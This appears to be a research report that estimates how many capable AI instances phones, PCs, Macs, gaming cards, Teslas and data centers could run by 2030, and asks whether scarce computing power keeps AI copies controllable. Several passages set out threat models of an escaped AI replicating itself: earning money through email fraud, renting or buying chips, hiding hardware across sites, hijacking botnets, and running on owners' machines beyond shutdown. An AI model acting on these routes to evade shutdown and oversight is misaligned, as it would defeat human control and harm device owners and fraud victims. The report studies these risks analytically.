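Criminals have built very large botnets, networks of devices they control without the owners' knowledge. Mirai had about 600,000 cameras, routers and similar gadgets at its peak in 2016, and its operators used it to knock websites offline with floods of traffic. The US Justice Department connected 911 S5, which it shut down in 2024, to more than 19 million internet addresses. The botnet's customers hid behind victims' home connections to commit fraud. In 2025, Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, who had infected more than 10 million devices, many of them cheap TV boxes, and made money partly from fake ad clicks.

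Those numbers overstate the capacity for AI. The 19 million figure counts internet addresses rather than devices, and the addresses accumulated over years. Cameras, routers and TV boxes also have too little memory for a useful model. About 1 percent of the world's phones, computers and cars can hold a 32-billion-parameter model and the cache for a long task. A botnet of 10 million devices in the same mix would therefore have fewer than 100,000 suitable machines (own arithmetic).

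Floods of traffic, fraud and fake clicks also use very little of each device's resources, which helps explain why owners go so long without noticing them. AI inference uses enough to make a phone hot and drain its battery in a few hours. On a PC, it would run the fans, slow down games and other programs, and take up several gigabytes of memory. The model's weights are also a download of several gigabytes, and an internet provider or a company's security team could see the same download going to many machines.

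Cryptocurrency mining is the closest comparison to running AI because it also works the processor hard. In 2018 the security company Proofpoint estimated that one mining botnet, Smominru, had more than 526,000 Windows machines, most of which it believed were servers. So heavy processor use does not always lead to malware being removed quickly, especially from machines that nobody sits in front of. But Smominru was much smaller than the largest botnets that use little processing power.

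An AI that escaped its developer's control might try to use such hardware to run copies of itself. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models, found no decisive barrier to such copies spreading on a large scale. METR expected the copies to pay for much of their computing power. With 5 percent of the market for one common type of email fraud, they could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They might then rent data-center chips despite identity checks, or buy gaming cards in shops. METR estimated that gaming cards made up about 10 percent of the world's computing power for inference. It also thought the copies could hide most of their hardware if they spread it over many sites.

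At $2.50 an hour each, $300 million would rent about 14,000 H100s for a year. Their combined memory could hold about 2,200 copies of a trillion-parameter model's weights at 4 bits, and each copy could work on many tasks at once (own arithmetic). This supports METR's emphasis on money, since no plausible collection of stolen phones and laptops could run a model of that size as well as these chips could. Still, 14,000 chips are only about 0.03 percent of the 42 million H100-equivalents sold by the third quarter of 2026.

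The UK AI Security Institute was more doubtful in *RepliBench* (2025), which tests the skills an AI would need to copy itself. Models at the time could set up rented cloud computers but struggled to pass identity checks and keep their copies running reliably. The institute concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication yet, though they were improving quickly. Models have become far more capable since, so these results are now weak evidence against METR's view.

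METR's analysis may also give too little weight to theft. Human criminals built all the botnets described above, and an AI that is very good at finding security flaws could break into more machines, including well-equipped ones. It would still be limited by heat, memory and slow speed, and the more machines it used, the more people would be looking for it.

### How much capacity to count on

The table shows estimates of the share of each device class that could be running a model, with the owner's consent, at a typical moment around 2030. Each estimate is the share of owners who take part, either by running models for themselves or by lending their devices, multiplied by the share of the day that those devices are free and have power. All the inputs are assumptions.

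| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 25% × 0.4% = 0.1% | 10% × 20% = 2% | 35% × 30% = about 10% |
| PCs with NPUs | 10% × 2% = 0.2% | 20% × 20% = 4% | 50% × 40% = 20% |
| Gaming cards | 1% × 30% = 0.3% | 10% × 50% = 5% | 40% × 60% = 24% |
| Macs with Apple chips | 2% × 25% = 0.5% | 20% × 40% = 8% | 50% × 60% = 30% |
| Teslas | 0% | 10% × 20% = 2% | 50% × 40% = 20% |

The low case assumes that today's habits continue. A quarter of phone owners ask a model on their phone about ten questions a day, and hardly anyone lends a device. The case counts 0.3 percent of gaming cards, five times Salad's current share, to allow for other networks and for people who run models for themselves. It counts no Teslas because Tesla may never open customers' cars to this work, and Megapods give it less reason to.

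In the middle case, background agents become useful enough that 10 to 20 percent of owners leave one running for part of the day. This is well above Folding@home's share, but these owners would benefit themselves. About 17 percent of the Teslas ever delivered have an active subscription to the company's driver-assistance software, which is a rough guide to how many owners will pay for software they use every day (own arithmetic, from the subscription count 苏 reports). The estimate is lower for phones than for computers because phones need to be charging, and highest for Macs because many are desktops and people already buy them for agents.

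The high case requires Apple, Google, Microsoft and Tesla to build support for AI work into their products and turn it on for most owners who don't object. Even then, phone availability would reach only about 10 percent, because many people charge their phones for just a few hours and the makers would stop the work whenever a phone got hot.

The table gives an average for each class of device. People who bought a 24 GB graphics card or a Mac with 128 GB of memory often did so to run AI, so the share of those machines in use could easily be two or three times the average for their class.

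## How many capable AI instances could run outside data centers by 2030?

At the end of 2030, phones, computers and cars could be running about 14 million AI instances at a typical moment, if each only has to match the best models of late 2026. If each has to match the best models of 2030, the figure is about 10,000. Both are middle estimates with very wide ranges. Data centers could run about 6 billion instances at the late-2026 level or 250 million at the 2030 level.

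The count for each type of device multiplies three numbers:

instances = devices in use × share with enough memory × share available at a typical moment

A further step adjusts for speed. The reference speed is 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI assumes users expect:

full-speed equivalents = instances × tokens per second ÷ 35

If 700 million PCs with NPUs are in use, 35 percent of them have enough memory and 4 percent of those are available, they could run 9.8 million instances. At 8 tokens per second each, these instances would do as much work as 2.2 million instances at the reference speed. This estimate excludes instances slower than 8 tokens per second, which is roughly the pace of human thought.

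All 2030 totals without a named source are this report's calculations. They are based on one instance per device, although a gaming graphics card or a computer with a lot of memory could often run several.

### The devices of 2030

The number of phones should stay near 4.5 billion. PCs with NPUs will multiply as they replace older machines. If makers sell an average of 130 million a year and a total of 80 million wear out by 2030, the number in use will rise from 130 million to 700 million. Tesla's fleet would reach about 17 million at the present rate of deliveries.

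Computers with at least 128 GB of fast memory get their own row because they matter most for large models. The estimate of 5 million such computers by 2030 assumes memory prices fall somewhat after 2028.

| | In use in 2030 | Can hold 32 billion parameters | Tokens per second | Can hold 8 billion parameters | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 4.5 billion | 0% | | 30% | 8 |
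| PCs with NPUs | 700 million | 35% | 8 | 95% | 30 |
| Macs with less than 128 GB | 130 million | 20% | 14 | 95% | 30 |
| Gaming cards | 120 million | 10% | 55 | 95% | 70 |
| Computers with 128 GB or more | 5 million | 100% | 22 | 100% | 80 |
| Teslas | 17 million | 40% | 30 | 80% | 110 |

The memory shares are assumptions that allow for the memory shortage.

The speeds are memory bandwidth divided by the data read per token, which is 18 GB for the larger model and 5 GB for the smaller one, including a modest cache. The assumed bandwidths, in GB per second, are 70 for phones, 150 for PCs and typical Macs, 250 for Macs with at least 32 GB of memory, 400 for computers with 128 GB or more, 350 for typical gaming cards, and 1,000 for gaming cards with 24 GB. The assumed bandwidth for Teslas is 540, based on Musk's comparison of the AI4 computer with its predecessor. The estimate also reduces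 phone speeds by 40 percent to account for heat.

The availability figures come from the low, middle and high estimates in the previous section. For computers with 128 GB or more, the estimated shares available are 1, 20 and 60 percent, which are two to two and a half times the shares for ordinary Macs.

### Instances as capable as the best models of late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the best large open-weight models lag the best closed models by about four months, so they should match today's best closed models by spring 2027. The 2030 estimate depends mainly on how small a model with that ability will have become.

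The low case assumes that progress in shrinking models slows and that a capable model still needs 150 billion parameters. Such a model needs a computer with 128 GB of memory. If it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 12 billion parameters per token, it could generate about 50 tokens per second on that computer.

In the middle case, a capable model needs 32 billion parameters. This is consistent with the earlier estimate that a laptop model could match Claude Fable 5 in coding and reasoning by early 2029, though perhaps not in broad knowledge. In the high case, a capable model needs only 8 billion parameters and can run on a phone with 12 GB of memory. A model that small would probably have to look up many facts online.

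| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters needed | 150 billion | 32 billion | 8 billion |
| Smartphones | 0 | 0 | 135 million |
| PCs with NPUs | 0 | 9.8 million | 133 million |
| Macs with less than 128 GB | 0 | 2.1 million | 37 million |
| Gaming cards | 0 | 0.6 million | 27 million |
| Computers with 128 GB or more | 50,000 | 1 million | 3 million |
| Teslas | 0 | 0.1 million | 2.7 million |
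| **All instances** | **50,000** | **13.6 million** | **338 million** |
| **Full-speed equivalents** | **70,000** | **4.8 million** | **247 million** |

The high case is nearly 7,000 times the low one. It requires models to shrink dramatically and Apple, Google and Microsoft to turn on background AI work for most of their users, both of which are unlikely. The low case is also somewhat extreme. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B already scores close to open-weight models many times its size, so it would be disappointing if a capable model needed 150 billion parameters after four more years.

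Phones contribute nothing in the middle case, even though they outnumber all the other devices several times over.

### Instances that keep up with the best models of 2030

Strictly, no instances outside data centers would meet this standard, because the best models are closed and open-weight models lag behind them by roughly four months. The next table therefore counts a model if it is about as good as the best open-weight models of the day.

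The middle case assumes that these models still have about a trillion parameters and need 500 to 600 GB of memory. If 100,000 computers have 512 GB each and owners connect them in pairs, they can hold 50,000 copies. At 20 percent availability, 10,000 of them would be running at any given time. Pairs of Mac Studios already run models of this size at about 20 tokens per second, and 25 is a reasonable guess for 2030.

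The high case assumes that a model with 150 billion parameters is capable enough to count. It also assumes that Tesla has put its AI5 computer, which may have 144 GB of memory, into 3 million cars. In the low case, companies stop releasing the weights of their best models, as some already have.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, PCs, gaming cards and Macs with less than 128 GB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
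| Computers with 128 GB or more | 0 | 10,000 | 3 million |
| Teslas | 0 | 0 | 0.6 million |
| **All instances** | **0** | **10,000** | **3.6 million** |
| **Full-speed equivalents** | **0** | **7,000** | **5.1 million** |

The total depends heavily on how long a lag behind the frontier is acceptable. Models that fit on a gaming card trail the frontier by perhaps 10 to 16 months. If that lag were acceptable, the best 32-billion-parameter models would count, and the total would rise from 10,000 to the 13.6 million in the previous table.

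### What data centers could run

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index is a better measure for data centers than H100-equivalents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) uses it to estimate how much agent work a chip can serve, in units of Nvidia's GB300.

The index reflects arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, the amount of memory and the links between chips. The amount of memory determines how many agents' caches fit at once. Fast links let many chips share one copy of the weights, which leaves more room for caches.

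Recent chips look very different on the index. A GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed of an H100 but about 25 times its capacity for agent work, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). The links between chips account for part of that difference. GB300 chips in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity of B300 chips in groups of eight, although both use the same silicon. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* also reports a large gap in a benchmark, with 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a chip with more memory than the H100.

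The shift to such chips explains why, as Li reported in November 2026, the capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The earlier comparison of devices and data centers in H100-equivalents therefore overstated the relative capacity of devices, since a phone has little memory and no fast links to other phones.

The best starting point for 2030 is an estimate of how many agents the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) puts the number at tens to hundreds of millions using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model. It defines an agent as one session of a model running continuously. Li and Bye started from forecast shipments of high-bandwidth memory, whose supply limits how many AI chips companies can make. They converted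 the shipments into a number of GB300s and multiplied by the number of agents each could run.

Epoch AI's estimate of the world's token supply provides a check on the figure of 1.9 billion agents. Epoch AI calculated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 6 billion tokens per second running Kimi K2.6 if each request had a 25,000-token prompt, which is typical of coding agents. It expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would bring the supply to 69 billion tokens per second by the end of 2027. That is enough for 2 billion agents at 35 tokens per second each (own arithmetic). The close match is partly luck, since the two estimates cover different chips and models.

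Growth after 2027 is much harder to predict. Since 2024, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months, or grown about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI also reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter to the next in 2026, so not every supplier is slowing down.

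The table has three scenarios for the three years after 2027. In the slow scenario, yearly production stays at its 2027 level, and the stock of chips grows 2.9-fold. In the middle one, production keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and the stock grows about 17-fold. The fast scenario uses Epoch AI's figure of 3.4-fold yearly growth in inference capacity, which multiplies capacity by 39 over the three years.

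The table counts devices only when they are available, so it similarly counts only a fifth of data center capacity, the share Li and Bye conservatively assume is used to serve paying customers. The figures for late-2026 capability start from 1.9 billion agents. Those for the best models of 2030 start from 33, 75 and 171 million agents, the low end, geometric midpoint and high end of Epoch AI's range for the most capable models.

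| Growth after 2027 | As capable as the best of late 2026 | Best models of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow: production stops growing | 1.1 billion | 19 million |
| Middle: production grows 2.5-fold a year | 6.3 billion | 250 million |
| Fast: capacity grows 3.4-fold a year | 15 billion | 1.3 billion |

The slow scenario deserves more weight than its name suggests. If production grew 2.5-fold a year until 2030, the world would have about 2.1 billion H100-equivalents. If these used as much power per H100-equivalent as the chips sold through 2025, they would need about 3,200 GW, nearly as much electricity as the world uses today (own arithmetic). Newer chips will need far less power for the same work. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Nvidia's Koparkar (2026) reports that the Rubin system produces up to 30 times as much output per megawatt on agent tasks as the GB300 system. That is the vendor's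 best case, but even a 15-fold gain would let the number of agents grow much faster than power use.

The figures in the last column assume that the best models of 2030 need as much hardware per agent as today's. If they need ten times as much, the middle figure falls from 250 million to 25 million.

### How the two compare

At the late-2026 level of capability, devices in the middle case could run the equivalent of 4.8 million full-speed instances, compared with 6.3 billion in data centers. Devices would therefore add less than 0.1 percent to data center capacity, or about 0.4 percent if data centers grew slowly.

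Under the slow scenario, devices in the high case would add about 1 percent to the instances in data centers if both ran the same small model. The high case gives devices 247 million full-speed equivalents, more than a fifth of what data centers have in that scenario, but it assumes that a model with 8 billion parameters is good enough, and data centers could run that model too. At the speed Lambda reached with Llama 3.1 8B, a fifth of the chips in the slow scenario could run 19 billion instances. If long tasks cut the data centers' output by nine tenths, the devices would add about 13 percent (own arithmetic).

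In the middle cases, 10,000 instances of the best models of 2030 could run on devices and 250 million in data centers, or one on a device for every 25,000 in data centers.

### Many slow instances or a few fast ones

Data-center operators can run more AI instances at once if each runs more slowly. Nexithon Technologies describes tests of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system in which each request got 31.9 tokens per second when the system served 1,536 at once, and 160.9 when it served five. The first setting produced 61 times as many tokens in total, but the second answered each request faster. The same kind of machine could therefore be counted as 1,536 instances or as five, depending on the setting.

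Devices allow less choice, because most have only one user and little spare memory. In the middle case for late-2026 capability, PCs with NPUs run 72 percent of the instances but do 47 percent of the work, while gaming cards run 4 percent and do 20 percent.

Slow instances suit many separate jobs better than one long task, as do chains of pooled devices. A PC running at 8 tokens per second takes about 35 hours to write a million tokens, while a gaming card running at 55 tokens per second takes about 5 hours (own arithmetic).

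Many instances together, even fast ones, may not be much more capable than one. The futurist Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would be dramatically more capable. If he is right, counting instances overstates the importance of both data centers and devices.

### What would change the estimates

The estimated number of instances on devices depends most on availability. With a 32-billion-parameter model, moving from the low to the high availability estimates raises the total from 0.7 million to 64 million. Microsoft and Apple could narrow that range quickly by measuring how many computers run a local model and for how many hours a day. If either company let a local agent work overnight by default, the high estimates would be much more plausible.

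The size of model needed matters nearly as much. At middle availability, the total is 1 million instances if the job requires a model with 150 billion parameters and 70 million if 8 billion is enough. To find out which size is needed, researchers could give models with 8 billion, 32 billion and 150 billion parameters the same day-long jobs that the best models of late 2026 can finish. Exam scores can't answer this question because small models do much worse on long tasks.

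The model's design affects how fast instances run more than how many can run. If the 32-billion-parameter model used only 3 billion parameters per token, devices would read about 3.5 GB per token instead of 18 GB. Their combined output would rise from 4.8 million full-speed equivalents to about 24 million. Evidence that such sparse models can match dense ones on long tasks would justify using the higher figure.

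Memory matters less within the likely range. If 60 percent of PCs with NPUs could hold the larger model instead of 35 percent, the total would rise from 13.6 million to about 21 million. Sales figures by memory size would show which share is more accurate, especially figures from 2028 and 2029, since prices may fall by then.

For data centers, the slow and fast scenarios differ 13-fold because of the growth rate after 2027. A slowdown would show up early in sales of high-bandwidth memory in 2027 and 2028. The length of the text each agent works with matters about as much as the growth rate. Epoch AI's estimate of the token supply falls from 6 billion per second to 500 million when prompts grow from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens. The same drop would reduce the middle scenario from 6.3 billion instances to about 500 million, and the devices would then add about 1 percent.

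Better software, however, could increase the output of existing chips. Nexithon Technologies reports a test in which eight Nvidia chips served hundreds of coding agents. Keeping earlier context in shared storage, instead of processing it again, raised the same chips' output 3.7-fold.

### The argument that computing power is scarce

Some people expect the supply of computing power to keep the number of AI copies under control. The reasoning has four steps:

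1. Every copy of an AI needs computing power to run.
2. Most of the computing power is in data centers.
3. Data centers therefore limit how many copies can run.
4. The people who control the data centers can switch the copies off.

**Every copy of a model needs computing power**, but the amount needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. In the middle case, a gaming graphics card or a good laptop in 2030 will be able to do work that now requires one of the best models running in a data center. Only the best models of the day will still need a lot of computing power.

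**Data centers have most of the capacity to run AI.** In the tables, they do more than 99 percent of the work even in the slow scenario for data centers and the middle case for devices. The chips are also concentrated geographically. According to Epoch AI, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

Still, no single site or company dominates. According to Epoch AI, the largest data center had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, or 2 to 3 percent of the world total (own arithmetic). Record sites have been doubling in size every seven months, about as fast as the world total has grown. Epoch AI also finds that the leading AI companies don't use most of the world's computing power, though it thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could change that within a few years.

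Data centers limit the number of copies, but only loosely for models at the late-2026 level. A fifth of the chips could run more than a billion such instances even if production stopped growing in 2027. Scarcity could matter much more for the newest models. In the slow scenario, there is room for 19 million instances of the best models of 2030, or about 2 million if each needs ten times as much hardware. In the middle cases, phones, laptops and cars barely raise either limit.

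Copies could also stay scarce because demand for tokens has been growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of large models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Some of those users might then run small models on their own computers, which would raise availability above the middle estimates.

The step that devices weaken most is the assumption that **the people in control can switch AI instances off**. An operator can cut the power to a data center, and a government can find a building that uses as much electricity as a town. But in the middle case, 13.6 million instances run on almost as many separate machines. Apple and Google could disable models on phones with an update, but phones contribute nothing to that total. Most of the instances run on PCs and Macs, whose owners can install what they like and keep a copy of the weights offline.

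### Do devices add too little to matter?

One argument for ignoring devices is that they would add little capacity. In the middle scenario, data centers in 2030 would add as much capacity in about half a day as all the devices provide in total (own arithmetic). Renting chips to run a million copies is also easier than organizing a million device owners, and copies in data centers are faster and can use better models.

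This reasoning is convincing for questions about total output, such as how much AI can speed up research or how many jobs it can do. It is also convincing for a race between AI companies, because the best models of the day run almost entirely in data centers.

It is weaker when the absolute number matters. Running around the clock, the 4.8 million full-speed equivalents in the middle case would run for as many hours as 20 million full-time employees work (own arithmetic). But they would normally be doing separate jobs for their owners, and nobody could direct them all.

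The percentage also means little if governments switch off every data center, because devices would then go from less than 0.1 percent of the world's AI capacity to almost all of it. An AI that had broken into many computers could keep running, though on a small scale. About 5 percent of the devices in the middle case can hold a 32-billion-parameter model, so a botnet of 10 million similar devices would include about 540,000 suitable machines, compared with fewer than 100,000 today (own arithmetic). Most would generate about 8 tokens per second, and many would be switched off or busy at any moment.

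A small share could also be enough if small models can do serious harm. Epoch AI tested a large open-weight model, GLM 5.3, on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Without human help, the model analyzed security fixes that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they repaired and built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

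That experiment is good evidence about open weights but provides little evidence about small models. GLM 5.3 has 744 billion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis, so its weights take 372 GB at 4 bits each. It might fit on one Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, but not on a gaming card. If the number of parameters needed for the same performance keeps halving every three and a half months, a 32-billion-parameter model could do what GLM 5.3 did in early 2028 (own arithmetic). The tests behind that trend didn't include hacking, so it could take longer.

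The damage would also depend on how well software is defended. A model that could break into today's browsers might fail against software that a much better model had checked and repaired, though this would not help much where people are slow to install the repairs. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who experienced a cyber incident, but three months is too short a period to be reassuring about 2030.

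If one copy is enough to do harm, though, scarce computing power offers little protection, even if phones and PCs can't be used, because someone with $1,000 can rent the chips for a few days. Limits on computing power can prevent only harms that require a great many copies, and nearly all of those copies would have to run in data centers.
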